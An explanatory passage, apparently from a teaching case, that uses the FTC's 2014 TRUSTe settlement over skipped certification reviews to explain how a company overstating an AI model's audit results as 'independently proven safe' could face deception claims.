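A regulator can act against a certifier without waiting for an injury. TRUSTe, whose privacy seal attracted untrustworthy websites, told the public it re-checked every certified company each year. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the settlement barred it from misrepresenting how it certifies companies.

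TRUSTe had promised a check and not done it, which was enough for a charge of deception. The Commission did not have to show that any of those websites had misused anyone's data. If Pell Ashdown advertised quarterly re-tests of Finch 2 and skipped two of them, the Commission could bring a similar case even if Finch 2 had behaved perfectly.

Larkmoor can also deceive people with an honest report. If it advertises Finch 2 as "independently proven safe" based on a limited assurance opinion on 2,000 undisguised English requests, the false claim is Larkmoor's own. The federal law that the Commission enforces doesn't give private citizens a right to sue, so Adeyemi couldn't sue under it. But she could show the jury the advertisement and ask why Larkmoor claimed more than its auditor would sign.
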